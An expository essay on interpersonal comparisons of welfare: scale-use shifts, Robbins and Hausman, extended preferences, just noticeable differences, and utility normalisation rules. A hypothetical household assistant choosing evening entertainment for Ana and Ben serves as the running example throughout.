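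Suppose a man rates his life at 7 before losing his job, 4 soon afterwards and 6 two years later. If he still uses the scale the same way, he has recovered two thirds of the wellbeing he lost. But perhaps he now compares his life with his worst months, and gives a 6 to what he would once have called a 5. In that case he has recovered only one third, and a system that learned from his later answers would underestimate the lasting harm of unemployment, just as it would underestimate the value of heating to the tenant who had stopped imagining a warm flat.

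Following the same people over time doesn't remove the problem, because the way they use the scale can change within weeks. When Benjamin and colleagues repeated their calibration questions after a median of seven weeks, only about 55% of the variation in people's shifters had persisted, compared with almost 90% for stretchers. Randomised experiments have a related weakness. When people left Facebook for a month, the rise in their reported wellbeing shows a gain only if the break didn't change how they used the scale.

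Benjamin and colleagues suggest studying adaptation after correcting for scale use. If the unemployed man rated the same grey circles 10 points higher after two years, his recovery would look doubtful. If he rated them as before, he might still have changed how he judges lives, which his circle ratings wouldn't show. Records of his feelings during the day would help here, because the boundary between pleasant and unpleasant is likely to be more stable than the meaning of a 6. If he spends no more time in unpleasant states than before he lost his job, he has probably adapted at least in how he feels.

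## Whether one person's gain can be compared with another's

Judging whether the unemployed man has recovered means comparing him with his earlier self. When Ana enjoys a film that bores Ben, the household assistant has to judge whether her gain is larger than his loss, which is an interpersonal comparison. Their choices, facial expressions and questionnaire answers support such a comparison only if we also assume, respectively, that Ana and Ben are equally consistent, are equally expressive, and use the rating scale in the same way. Sceptics think that no evidence could justify these assumptions, and some add that there is no fact that would make them true or false.

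### Comparing levels and comparing gains

*Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of comparison. People compare levels when they judge that someone alive today is better off than the average slave in ancient Rome. They compare gains and losses when they judge that a child in a malarial region gains more from a mosquito net than a donor loses by giving $5 to pay for it.

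Suppose the assistant can choose either silence or a film, and has a utility function for each person, including Ben. Adding 10 to all of Ben's utilities, or multiplying them all by 5, doesn't change his preferences, but it can change what the assistant should do.

| Ben's numbers | Ana: silence, film | Ben: silence, film | Larger total | Better for whoever is worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6, 9 | 2, 1 | Film | Silence |
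| Plus 10 | 6, 9 | 12, 11 | Film | Film |
| Times 5 | 6, 9 | 10, 5 | Silence | Silence |

Utilitarians, who want the largest total, need to compare gains but not levels, so adding 10 to all of one person's scores doesn't change which option they prefer. Someone who wants to help whoever is worse off needs to compare levels. Prioritarians, who give a gain more weight the worse off its recipient is, need both. *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List, 2002) adds comparisons with a shared zero line, such as the boundary between pleasure and pain. These might be enough for someone who only wants to bring everyone above the line.

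Ranking options for a group is hard without some way to compare people's welfare. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method can combine people's rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking and meet four modest conditions. The method must work whatever people's preferences are, it must rank one option above another if everyone prefers it, its ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person may always get their way. The result still holds if we also know people's attitudes to gambles. But as List explains, suitable methods exist once we can compare people's levels of welfare, their gains, or their positions relative to a zero line.

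Some economists try to avoid comparing people's gains and losses by asking whether the winners from a policy could compensate the losers with money. Greaves and Lederman object that this amounts to assuming an extra dollar adds the same welfare for everyone, rich or poor.

### What Robbins denied

The best-known sceptic, the economist Lionel Robbins (1932), was attacking a popular argument for redistribution, which held that an extra pound is worth less to you the more money you have, so it is worth less to the rich than to the poor, and moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction. Robbins accepted that an extra pound is worth less to a person as they get richer, but denied that anything follows about its worth to a rich person compared with a poor one.

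He supported this by comparing two disagreements. If you and I disagree about which of two goods A prefers, we can ask A or watch what A does. If we disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, asking won't help, because each may claim to get more. Testing their blood "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction". If someone from another civilisation insisted that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as members of a lower caste, we couldn't prove him wrong.

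Readers have taken Robbins to mean that comparisons are meaningless, that they are unverifiable, or that they are value judgements. The first claim comes from Arrow, who wrote in 1951 that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning". Robbins said that observation and introspection could never verify such comparisons, and also that the comparisons are "essentially normative". But a claim can be unverifiable without being a value judgement, such as a guess about how many hairs Julius Caesar had when he died.

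Robbins accepted comparisons between people. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes a 1938 article in which he described his own politics as "provisional utilitarianism". He thought that political calculations should usually treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, and asked only that economists admit this assumption came from ethics.

The claim about verification is the strongest of the three. A's later choices will tend to reveal a mistake about which good A prefers, but neither person's choices will ever reveal a mistake about how many of A's units equal one of B's. The objection that Robbins applies a double standard, since A might also lie about which good A prefers, overlooks this difference. Preferences alone therefore can't verify a comparison, but other things might count as evidence, and there may still be a fact to find.

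### Hausman's argument against preference satisfaction

In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Hausman turned this difficulty into an argument about what welfare is. It can be set out in six steps.

1. Suppose that welfare is preference satisfaction. Then Jill is better off than Ira exactly when the world matches her preferences to a greater extent than it matches his. Their feelings don't come into it.
2. If all we have is each person's ranking, we can compare only the very top and the very bottom. We might try counting how many options lie below each person's present situation, but the count depends on how finely we divide the options, and if we include gambles it is infinite.
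3. If the preferences have an interval scale with a highest and a lowest point, there is exactly one correct method, which is to give everyone's worst option 0 and best option 1. At the bottom, a person's preferences aren't satisfied at all, so nobody can be lower.
4. This method gives ethically unacceptable results.
5. Benevolence and justice require acceptable comparisons, so a theory of welfare that can't supply them is untenable.
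6. Welfare is therefore not preference satisfaction.

Scoring people against the best they can imagine might give unacceptable results. Suppose Ben can imagine nothing better than an evening of cards, while Ana can imagine a life of opera houses and mountain villas. If they spend the same pleasant evening at home, Ben scores near 1 and Ana scores much lower. Ana could match Ben's score by losing the ability to imagine a better life.

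The third step is open to challenge. Greaves and Lederman suggest that some people may simply want things more strongly than others do, and that this strength could be a basic psychological fact, comparable between people. If so, two people at the bottom of their own preference rankings could be frustrated to different degrees. Hausman would answer that this brings in something other than how far preferences are satisfied. That is a fair reply to anyone who defines utility as a position in a ranking, but a desire theorist doesn't have to define welfare so narrowly.

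A defender of preference satisfaction could also argue that the results are acceptable once we count only the preferences people would have if they were rational and informed. Ana, for example, might no longer dream of villas. Hausman grants that this removes some of the strange cases but still thinks the method is implausible.

In her 1996 reply, *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the philosopher Ruth Weintraub rejects Hausman's arguments for his method. She adds that requiring a theory of welfare to allow ethically acceptable comparisons would also undermine other plausible theories of what is good for people. List theorists, for example, have to decide how much friendship makes up for how much ill health before they can say who is better off. One could also deny that justice requires comparing welfare. John Rawls proposed comparing people's shares of "primary goods",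 such as income and liberties, and Amartya Sen proposed comparing what they are able to do and be.

So Hausman's argument counts heavily against the view that welfare consists in preference satisfaction and preferences are only rankings. Hedonists can accept the argument and still compare welfare between people.

### Would you rather be Ana or Ben?

The economist John Harsanyi thought that preferences could be used to compare well-being across people if they covered more than a person's own circumstances. For example, one could ask people whether they would rather be Ana, with Ana's tastes, watching a film, or Ben, with Ben's tastes, playing cards. Philosophers call the answers extended preferences. A ranking of such options compares levels of well-being, because it puts Ana's evening and Ben's in one order. If the ranking also covers gambles over these options, it compares Ana's and Ben's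 gains as well.

This works only if people give the same answers. If Carla would rather be Ana and David would rather be Ben, we can't say who is better off without choosing between Carla and David. Harsanyi argued that everyone would agree. If two people's preferences differ, something caused the difference, such as their genes or upbringing. If the description of each life includes those causes, nothing is left to make their preferences differ.

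Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, shows what is wrong with this argument. Suppose that your preferences between comfort *c* and excitement *e* depend on your age *t*, so that you care more about comfort as you get older. Either of these utility functions represents your preferences at every age:

U = (*t*/100) × log *c* + (1 − *t*/100) × log *e*

V = log *c* + (100/*t* − 1) × log *e*

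Take a life with 100 units of comfort and 10 of excitement, and use logarithms to base 10.

| Age | U | V |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 3 |

U rises with age and V falls, but V is U divided by *t*/100, so at any given age both rank all combinations of comfort and excitement the same way. Neither shows whether you would rather be 25 or 50, because age enters the functions only as a cause of your preferences between comfort and excitement.

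Harsanyi's universal function has the same defect. It might predict what anyone with a given history would prefer, but the result is a separate ranking for each history. Similarly, a law that predicted which language children will speak from where they grow up would hold for everyone without giving us a universal language.

Broome uses the example of choosing between being an academic and being a financial adviser. He prefers to be an academic because he values adding to knowledge, even though he knows he would value other things if he were a financial adviser with an adviser's upbringing and tastes. He expects an adviser to have the opposite preference. Even with a full description of what caused both people's values, each would still judge the two lives by their own values.

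Broome finds a second argument in Harsanyi. If Broome had all of Ben's characteristics, nothing of Broome would be left, so that life would be exactly as good for him as it is for Ben. The same is true of anyone who imagines having Ben's characteristics, so informed and rational people should agree about how good Ben's life is. Broome accepts most of this but denies that his preferring Ben's life could make it better than Ana's. He also doubts that there is always a fact about which of two lives is better, so reasonable people could disagree. He is sure that comparisons are possible, and concludes that they must rest on something other than preferences.

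### Later versions of extended preferences

It isn't obvious what it means for Ana to prefer being Ben, since Ana can't be Ben. Matthew Adler (2014), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons*, still bases comparisons on extended preferences, but he treats a preference between two different people's lives as a judgement about which of them is better off. Greaves and Lederman reply that this gives up Harsanyi's aim of deriving comparisons from preferences, because Adler's judgements already are comparisons.

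Greaves and Lederman think that extended preferences make sense as they stand. They borrow a story from the philosopher John Perry, who noticed a trail of sugar on a supermarket floor and wondered which shopper was making the mess. He already believed that someone was spilling sugar, but he stopped to fix the bag in his own cart only when he came to believe "I am spilling sugar". Preferences, like beliefs, can be about who one is. People can also prefer something they know is impossible, as an incurable patient prefers to be well.

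Their objection is that extended preferences can conflict with what people want for themselves. Suppose Ana and Ben each prefer a film to cards, but each would want to play cards if they were the other. Suppose also that everyone, including the two of them, would rather be Ana with cards than Ben with a film, and would rather be Ben with cards than Ana with a film. We then get a circle:

- Ana with a film is better off than Ana with cards, because she prefers films.
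- Ana with cards is better off than Ben with a film, because everyone would rather be her.
- Ben with a film is better off than Ben with cards, because he prefers films.
- Ben with cards is better off than Ana with a film, because everyone would rather be him.

A defender could avoid the circularity by letting everyone's extended preferences overrule Ana's and Ben's preferences about their own evenings, but then welfare would no longer be the satisfaction of a person's own preferences.

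Alternatively, a defender could say that informed, rational people never prefer a worse life to a better one. Everyone would then have to respect Ana's preferences about her own evenings. But if people can still disagree about whether to be Ana or Ben, neither life can count as better. In a country of millions, at least one person will probably disagree with the rest about almost any pair of lives. If even one rational person thought education was a curse, we couldn't say that a life with more education is better than an otherwise identical life with less.

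A defender could also insist that fully rational people would agree about everything. But this is circular, because we need to know which lives are better to know which preferences are rational, and vice versa. Greaves and Lederman conclude that people who identify welfare with preference satisfaction should look for another way to compare welfare between people.

If the assistant asked a thousand people whether they would rather be Ana or Ben, it would learn who they think is better off and something about what they value. Their opinions about who is better off would still need evidence.

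### Just noticeable differences

Hedonists can say that pleasure is a real feature of experience, much as loudness is. If so, Ana's pleasure either exceeds Ben's boredom or doesn't, even if nobody can find out which. To measure the two experiences, hedonists need a unit that is the same for both people.

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed using the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice as a unit, and held that this unit is equal for everyone. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng later supported the unit with an argument about fairness, which assumes that a change should go ahead if at least half of the people affected favour it and nobody objects. Suppose a change gives Ana a barely noticeable gain and causes Ben a loss slightly too small for him to notice. Ana favours the change and Ben doesn't object, so it should go ahead. But if Ben's unit counted for more than Ana's,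 his unnoticed loss could outweigh her gain, and the change should then be rejected. The same reasoning applies with the roles reversed, so under Ng's principle their units must count equally.

Rossella Argenziano and Itzhak Gilboa reached the same weights from a different principle, that a social ranking should count a change affecting only one person if and only if that person notices it. Ng (1997) also defends the general approach, arguing that economists should prefer objective concepts such as choice where those are enough, but compare subjective happiness when they need to.

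Experiments can measure this unit, but noticing more steps isn't the same as feeling more. If Ana can distinguish forty grades between a dreadful evening and a wonderful one, and Ben only ten, going from one extreme to the other counts four times as much for her. Her feelings may cover a wider range, or she may just sort them more finely, as a ruler marked in millimetres divides the same length into more parts than one marked in centimetres.

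Suppose a difference counts as just noticeable when a person picks the better option three times out of four. Under the logistic choice rule, the product of consistency and utility difference is then ln 3. On the music evenings the product was ln 9, or twice as much, for Ben in favour of leaving and for Ana in favour of staying, so each difference comes to two noticeable steps. The method treats the two differences as equal only because it assigns everyone the same consistency, which their choices can't confirm. Ng's principle may be a fair way to settle disputes between people whose feelings we can't measure, but it doesn't show that their feelings are equal.

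### Comparison as part of understanding other people

List compares the problem to translation. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker say "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and either translation fits everything the speaker does if the rest of the dictionary is adjusted to match. Linguists translate anyway, using conventions and a preference for simplicity.

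Similarly, List shows that even if we knew everything about Ana's and Ben's choices, facial expressions and brain responses, this would not determine how their utilities compare. We could multiply all of Ben's utilities by ten and assume that he shows each unit of feeling one tenth as strongly, and every observation would fit as well as before. But the same evidence does determine comparisons if we assume that feelings produce outward signs in the same way in everyone. Signs that track how well off people are then let us compare levels, and signs that track changes let us compare gains.

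List describes three attitudes to this assumption. A realist thinks it is true, perhaps because feelings depend on brain states in the same way in everyone. Harsanyi defended it as good scientific method, since we have no reason to assume a hidden difference between two people who behave alike. A sceptic replies that science gives us no reason to assume a similarity either. List concludes that evidence alone can't settle comparisons, but that we can still make them in a way that isn't arbitrary.

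The philosopher Donald Davidson went further and argued that we already compare people when we attribute beliefs and desires to them. To interpret Ben's groan at the cards as reluctance, Ana has to assume that he is broadly like her in what he notices and cares about, so she uses her own values as a measure of his. On this view, we don't first understand each mind separately and then work out how to compare them.

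This seems right about what people want, because someone who assumed nothing in common with Ben couldn't tell whether he was complaining about the cards or welcoming them. It is less convincing about how much they want it. Ana can work out that Ben prefers films to cards, and that he prefers films to silence by a wider margin, without deciding whether his feelings are as strong as hers.

Harsanyi's appeal to method would also be strongest if Ana and Ben reacted identically to everything, but it would be least needed then, because treating their feelings as equal would be the obvious choice anyway. In practice they react differently, and someone has to decide how much of the difference is in what they feel and how much is in what they show.

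### Nero and the burning of Rome

In Sen's example, Nero's gain when Rome burned plainly didn't outweigh the loss to all the other Romans. We can know this without knowing exactly how Nero's feelings compared with anyone else's.

*Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) describes Sen's method, which allows a range of exchange rates between people's units instead of a single rate. It ranks one outcome above another only if that outcome is better at every rate in the range. Suppose Nero gained 10 units on his own scale and 1,000 Romans each lost 5 on theirs. Even if one of Nero's units were worth 100 of a Roman's, his gain would equal 1,000 Roman units, and their total loss would be 5,000. His gain would exceed their loss only if each of his units were worth more than 500 of theirs.

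The method is inconclusive in closer cases. In the original numbers for the film, Ana gained 3 units and Ben lost 1. If one of Ben's units could be worth between a fifth of one of Ana's and five times as much, the net effect lies between +2.8 and −2, and the assistant can't say whether the film did more good than harm. If Ben had lost only half a unit, the net effect would have been positive across the whole range.

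Pivato argues that rough comparisons are often obvious. If Zara and her family are healthy, safe and comfortable while Juan and his are dying of haemorrhagic fever, Zara is better off on any account of welfare. He adds that people regularly compare versions of themselves with different tastes. A woman may remember enjoying the piano less as a teenager than she does now. Someone deciding whether to have therapy has to compare the person they are with the person they would become. Pivato thinks that if we can compare minds that differ this much within one life, we can probably compare some minds that belong to different people.

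Memory makes the comparison easier within one life, but it is unreliable, since the colonoscopy patients remembered a longer procedure as less bad. Still, Pivato's examples count against the claim that comparing people with different preferences is meaningless. He also shows how to build wider comparisons from narrow ones. Suppose each person can judge accurately only between people much like themselves. If Ana can compare herself with Carla, and Carla can compare herself with Ben, we may be able to rank Ana and Ben by combining the two judgements, provided the judgements are consistent. Small errors would presumably add up over a long chain.

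Someone still has to choose the range of exchange rates. A sceptic who allowed any rate could rank one outcome above another only when nobody was worse off in it, and so could not condemn the fire. The method therefore relies less on an assumption of rough similarity, but still needs one.

### The utility monster

Nozick imagined a utility monster, a being that gains far more from any resource than other people lose by giving it up. A utilitarian would apparently have to give it everything. In a passage List quotes, the economist William Stanley Jevons had already suggested that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another, and that we could never discover the difference if it were the same in every direction.

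If Ben announced that he was such a being, Robbins would have to say that nobody could refute him, any more than they could refute the man who spoke for his caste. On the view Hausman attacks, Ben's claim has no content if preferences only rank outcomes, because a ranking doesn't show how much anyone gains. If preferences have a top and a bottom, then on the same view no one can gain more than the distance between them, which is the same for everyone. This limit keeps Ben from taking everything, but it also implies that a person in agony has no more at stake than a person who is slightly bored, if what each stands to gain or lose covers an equal share of that person's scale.

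Extended preferences give no clear answer either, because people who value intense experience might want to be the utility monster and others might not. Counting just noticeable differences at least makes it possible to test the claim that someone is a utility monster. If Ben distinguished a thousand times as many grades of pleasure as Ana, he would count as one by this method, even if he were only an unusually careful judge of his own moods.

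List's approach gives the most sensible answer if Ben behaves and responds like everyone else. We don't need a thousandfold difference to explain anything we observe, so we shouldn't posit one. We would need to reconsider the question for a being with a very different nervous system. Sen's method also excludes the monster, by limiting the range of exchange rates between people's gains. The similarity of human bodies is a reason to set such limits, although it doesn't determine exactly where they should be.

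None of this defends utilitarianism against Nozick. Even if we had good evidence that a utility monster existed, we would still have to decide whether it should get everything. Someone who gives priority to the worse off could accept that its gains are enormous and still reject giving it everything.

### Two people with the same injury

Suppose Ana and Ben break the same bone in the same way, and Ana screams while Ben hardly makes a sound. The assistant has one dose of painkiller.

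If it assumes that pain shows equally in everyone, it will conclude that Ben is in much less pain and give the dose to Ana. If it assumes that equal injuries hurt equally, it will conclude that Ben is hiding his pain. Both assumptions fit what it saw. The evidence that faces are weakly linked to feelings is a reason not to rely on the first assumption, but the same injury hurts some people more than others, so the second isn't safe either.

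More observation of Ben is of limited help. The assistant might recall that he also reacts quietly to jokes, good news and stubbed toes. That could mean he doesn't show much, but it would fit equally well if he felt everything less strongly, and Jevons said we could never discover which is true. Asking people whom they would rather be doesn't help, because they would have to guess who was in more pain before answering. Testing how finely Ben can distinguish degrees of heat wouldn't show how much the fracture hurts.

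Other evidence can change the comparison. Ben might say that he was brought up not to complain, or a doctor might find nerve damage that dulls the pain. Without such evidence, similar bodies and injuries are a better guide than the volume of a scream, because people can suppress a scream more easily than they can change how their nerves respond. The assistant should then treat the two as in roughly equal pain, with a wide margin of error, and choose on other grounds, such as who will wait longer for an ambulance. If Ben had only a bruise, the assistant could give the dose to Ana without knowing exactly how their pains compare.

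## Ways of putting different people's utilities on one scale

The assistant could give Ana the painkiller without knowing exactly how her pain compared with Ben's, because she had a fracture and he had only a bruise. On an ordinary evening their interests are more evenly matched, and the assistant has to pick one thing for both of them. To add up their utilities, it needs a normalisation, which is a rule for putting different people's utility functions on a common scale. Most of these rules use only people's preferences. The assistant can therefore apply them without knowing how strongly anyone feels, but the totals may not measure total welfare.

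### Harsanyi's theorem

The usual reason for adding utilities, rather than combining them in some other way, is a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns a group that has to rank options, including gambles, and it starts from two assumptions:

1. Each person's preferences, and the group's ranking, obey the standard axioms for choosing between gambles. A utility function can then represent each of them, with a gamble's value being the average over its outcomes.
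2. If everyone is indifferent between two options, the group ranks them equally.

If A and B are Ana's and Ben's utility functions, it follows that the group ranks options by a weighted sum:

W(*x*) = *a* × A(*x*) + *b* × B(*x*)

The second assumption implies that two gambles are equally good for the group if Ana and Ben are each indifferent between them. So W depends only on Ana's utility and Ben's. If a fair coin decides between two gambles, Ana's utility for the coin toss is the average of her utilities for the two gambles. The same is true of Ben's utility and, by the first assumption, of W. A biased coin gives weighted averages in the same way. W must therefore be a weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's utilities, plus a constant that affects no choice. If the group also prefers one gamble to another whenever at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the other, the weights can all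 be positive.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez et al., 2026) uses the theorem to justify weighted sums as a target for AI systems. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. A household that counted Ana a thousand times as heavily as Ben would still satisfy both assumptions. And if we multiply Ben's utilities by ten and divide his weight by ten, every total stays the same, so his weight means nothing until someone chooses a unit for his utilities, which his preferences don't determine.

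One can also object to applying the first assumption to a group. It implies that if giving the last concert ticket to Ana is exactly as good as giving it to Ben, tossing a coin to decide who gets it is no better than either. Many people would think tossing the coin is fairer.

### Equal ranges and equal variances

Range normalisation, the method in Hausman's argument, assigns each person's worst option a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. Variance normalisation instead makes everyone's utilities equally spread out. The variance is the average squared distance of a person's utilities from their own mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. Dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation gives everyone a variance of 1.

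Suppose Ana loves music and cares little about anything else, while Ben likes films and cards equally.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Total with equal ranges | Total with equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.38 |
| Film | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.24 |
| Cards | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ana's and Ben's utilities both already run from 0 to 1, so if we want equal ranges we can add them unchanged, and the film has the higher total. If we want equal variances, we divide each person's utilities by their standard deviation. Ana's utilities have a mean of 0.275 and a standard deviation of 0.42, while Ben's have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Dividing turns Ana's 1 into 2.38 and Ben's 1 into 2.00, and music then has the higher total.

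The film beats music whenever one of Ben's original units counts for more than 0.9 of one of Ana's. It counts for 1 if we equalize their ranges, so the film wins, and for 0.84 if we equalize their variances, so music wins. Ana's and Ben's feelings are the same in both columns, so the choice of scaling method alone changes the result.

### The case for an equal say

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) defend normalising utilities to equal variance. They mainly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and has to compare theories that each use their own unit, but they think their arguments also apply to comparisons between people. They think a normalisation should give every theory or person an equal say in the decision.

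They argue that equal ranges fail to do this when someone sorts nearly everything into two classes. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. She could save her family from a murderer at the door by lying. Equal ranges make the lie as bad on the strict theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one, so they imply that she should not lie, even though she is only 1% confident in the strict theory.

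Ben's preferences resemble the strict theory, since two options are at the top of his scale and two are at the bottom. Ana has a single favourite, so her other utilities are bunched near 0. Ben's utilities are more spread out than Ana's, so equalising the variances makes each of his units count for less.

MacAskill and colleagues also give two formal arguments. One treats a utility function as a point in space, with a coordinate for each option. Functions that give every option the same number lie on a straight line, and anyone with such a function has no influence on the choice. The distance from a person's point to that line can therefore measure how much say they have. If we use ordinary straight-line distance, it is proportional to the standard deviation, so an equal say requires equal variances. If we use only the largest gap in any one coordinate, an equal say requires equal ranges.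 MacAskill and colleagues accept that ordinary distance isn't obviously the right measure.

The other argument uses voting power. Suppose we give one person slightly more weight and ask how much the decision improves, on average, by that person's standards. For any two options, the chance that the extra weight reverses their order is proportional to the gap between them on the person's scale, and so is the benefit of reversing them. The expected benefit is therefore proportional to the gap squared. The average squared gap between two randomly chosen options is twice the variance, so equal variances give everyone the same expected benefit. Someone who cared only about the chance of changing the decision would equalise the average gap instead, which also picks music for Ana and Ben.

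These arguments are about influence, and whether they matter for welfare depends on what the normalisation is for. It might describe how people's utilities really compare. It might override real differences for the sake of fairness, so that a utility monster can't control every decision. Or it might provide a scale for reaching agreement where no real comparison exists. MacAskill and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether giving moral theories an equal say has any bearing on how the theories really compare. I see no reason to think that giving people an equal say has any bearing on how their utilities really compare. If music matters far more to Ana than anything matters to Ben, both rules erase that difference.

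### Rescaling for each choice separately

The assistant could rescale people's utilities afresh each evening, using only the options available that night. This is easy to do, but it can make the assistant's choices go round in a circle. Suppose Carla is staying with Ana and Ben, and the three have these utilities:

| Option | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Cards | 1 | 2 | 0 |
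| Music | 2 | 0 | 1 |

When there are only two options, every rule of this kind makes the gap in utility between them the same size for everyone, so the majority decides. Ana and Ben outvote Carla to choose cards over the film, Ana and Carla outvote Ben to choose music over cards, and Ben and Carla outvote Ana to choose the film over music. MacAskill and colleagues prove that any statistical rule that rescales choice by choice can produce a cycle like this.

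A single scale for all choices prevents the cycle, just as a fixed default did for the tuberculosis treatments. Here every total is 3, so the options tie. A single scale also allows some evenings to matter more to one person than to another, which rescaling each evening separately rules out. But the assistant then has to consider every choice Ana and Ben might face and how likely each one is. MacAskill and colleagues admit that people will often have little idea where an option falls on such a scale. They reply that they are describing which decisions are correct, and that finding a practical procedure is a separate task.

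### Duplicate options and hostile preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who worked with them on these rules, is less confident. He says in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the work failed in one sense, because no rule was better than the others in every way.

One of his doubts is that variances depend on distinctions nobody cares about. Suppose the assistant lists two albums as separate options, though neither Ana nor Ben minds which one plays. Ana's favourite now appears twice, so her standard deviation rises to 0.47, while Ben's falls slightly to 0.49. The film now scores 2.25 and either album scores 2.11, so listing music twice has made it lose. Splitting music's original probability between the two albums would prevent this, but someone would have to judge which options are duplicates.

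Equal ranges avoid this problem, and Armstrong finds that they have the best formal properties of the rules he compares, but they depend heavily on extreme options. Suppose Ana could also practise the bagpipes, which Ben would rate at −1 and Ana at 0. Nobody would choose this option, but including it doubles Ben's range, which halves the value of each of his units. Music then beats the film by 1.0 to 0.6. Armstrong doubts that the worst possible outcome should matter, and worries that counting it would encourage extortion. He is most drawn to a rule that makes the distance between a person's average option and their best one the same for everyone. With the original four options, the film wins under this rule by 2.14 to 1.38.

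People can also have a reason to lie under any of these rules. With equal ranges, Ana could turn the film's win into a tie by claiming to like films no more than silence.

Giving everyone an equal say also gives weight to hostile preferences. Suppose a lodger, Dora, cares only that Ben doesn't enjoy the evening. Her utilities are 1 for music and silence and 0 for the film and cards, the exact reverse of Ben's. Under both rules her preferences cancel his, and Ana gets her music. This happens even if Dora's grudge is faint, because the rules give full weight to anyone who isn't completely indifferent. One could exclude hostile preferences before adding up the utilities, but deciding which ones to exclude requires a moral judgement that can't be derived from the preferences themselves.

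### Bargaining solutions

Another approach is to ask what Ana and Ben would agree on. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the option that maximises the product of their gains, where each person's gain is measured from what they would get if they failed to agree. Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the ranking of the options stays the same and nobody has to choose weights.

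If Ana and Ben get silence when they can't agree, the film has a product of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and every other option has a product of 0. If the assistant can vary the entertainment from night to night, it can raise the product to 0.28 by playing music on four evenings in nine and showing films on the rest, which gives Ana an average of 0.5 and Ben 0.56. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead gives each person the same share of the largest gain they could have had, which means playing music on 47% of evenings.

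Both solutions depend on what happens without an agreement. If Ana owns the stereo and will play music unless she agrees to something else, no other option is better for her, so Ben gets nothing. The result then reflects who has power in the household as well as what people want.

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people to choose the best compromise between proposals affecting three equal groups. In one example, the first proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, and the second would save each group $51. The first has the larger sum of savings, but the second has the larger product. In cases like this, participants strongly preferred the option with the larger product. But the numbers were amounts of money, time or years of life rather than utilities. A participant who thinks each extra dollar saved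 helps a little less could choose the equal savings and still be maximising total welfare.

### Utilities with a common unit

*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) shows that, for choices between gambles, weighted sums, equal ranges and Nash's product differ only in the unit they use.

Suppose everyone's utility is the number of free hours they have, plus an amount that depends on their other circumstances. An extra hour then adds exactly 1 to anyone's utility, so a difference of 3 means the value of three hours for Ana and Ben alike. Caradonna and Raines allow the unit to be any way of changing a situation by an amount *t*. Adding 0 must change nothing, and adding one amount after another must have the same effect as adding their sum. A utility function is in this unit if, for every situation *x* and every feasible *t*,

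U(*x* with *t* units added) = U(*x*) + *t*

They call several people's utilities comparable if one unit works for all of them.

Some sets of utilities have no common unit. If Ana and Ben have the same preferences but his utilities are the squares of hers, a change that always adds 1 to her utility adds varying amounts to his. There is also no common unit if, in some situation, no change would make everyone better off, because adding a unit has to benefit everyone. Caradonna and Raines prove that when a common unit exists, a planner who compares differences in utility but not levels, treats people alike and otherwise follows Arrow's conditions must add the utilities.

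We can use a shift of probability away from silence as the unit for Ana's and Ben's utilities. In each row of this table, we divide each person's utilities by what that person would gain from the shift, so the shift is worth 1 to both.

| Probability moves from silence to | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Total for music | Total for film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Music or cards, 50% each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.2 |
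| Music (46%) or cards (54%) | 0.46 | 0.54 | 2.17 | 2.07 |

The second unit gives the same ranking as equal ranges, and the third gives almost exactly the same weights as equal variances. All three are common units, so requiring a common unit doesn't determine whether the assistant should play music or show a film.

Caradonna and Raines work out the general pattern for gambles over sums of money, where everyone agrees on the best and worst prizes. If the unit is a shift of probability in a fixed direction, the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum. Many directions are possible, so the weights aren't fixed. Shifting probability from the worst prize to the best gives everyone's utilities the same range. Nash's product comes from a unit that multiplies the probability of every prize except the worst by a fixed factor. If the worst prize has a utility of 0, this multiplies everyone's utility by that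 factor, so the logarithms of their utilities all rise by the same amount. Adding these logarithms ranks options in the same order as multiplying the utilities. When people's preferences are varied enough, these two kinds of unit and their combinations are the only ones possible.

This partly answers the complaint that we could just as well have used the squares of the traveller's utilities. In a varied enough group, the squared numbers generally wouldn't share a unit with anyone else's, so a planner who wants coherent sums has a reason to use the original numbers or their logarithms.

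Caradonna and Raines show when a planner can consistently treat different people's utilities as having the same unit. They make no claim about what anyone feels. Moving probability from silence to a film may thrill Ben and barely please Ana, but the first row of the table counts it as one unit for each of them. To treat that unit as an equal amount of welfare, we would need evidence that it does each person equal good.

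### Money as the unit

Money is the most familiar common unit. A commenter on Armstrong's essay suggests giving $1 the same value on every scale, which would base comparisons on everyday trade-offs instead of remote extremes. Money can also measure how much a person prefers one thing to another.

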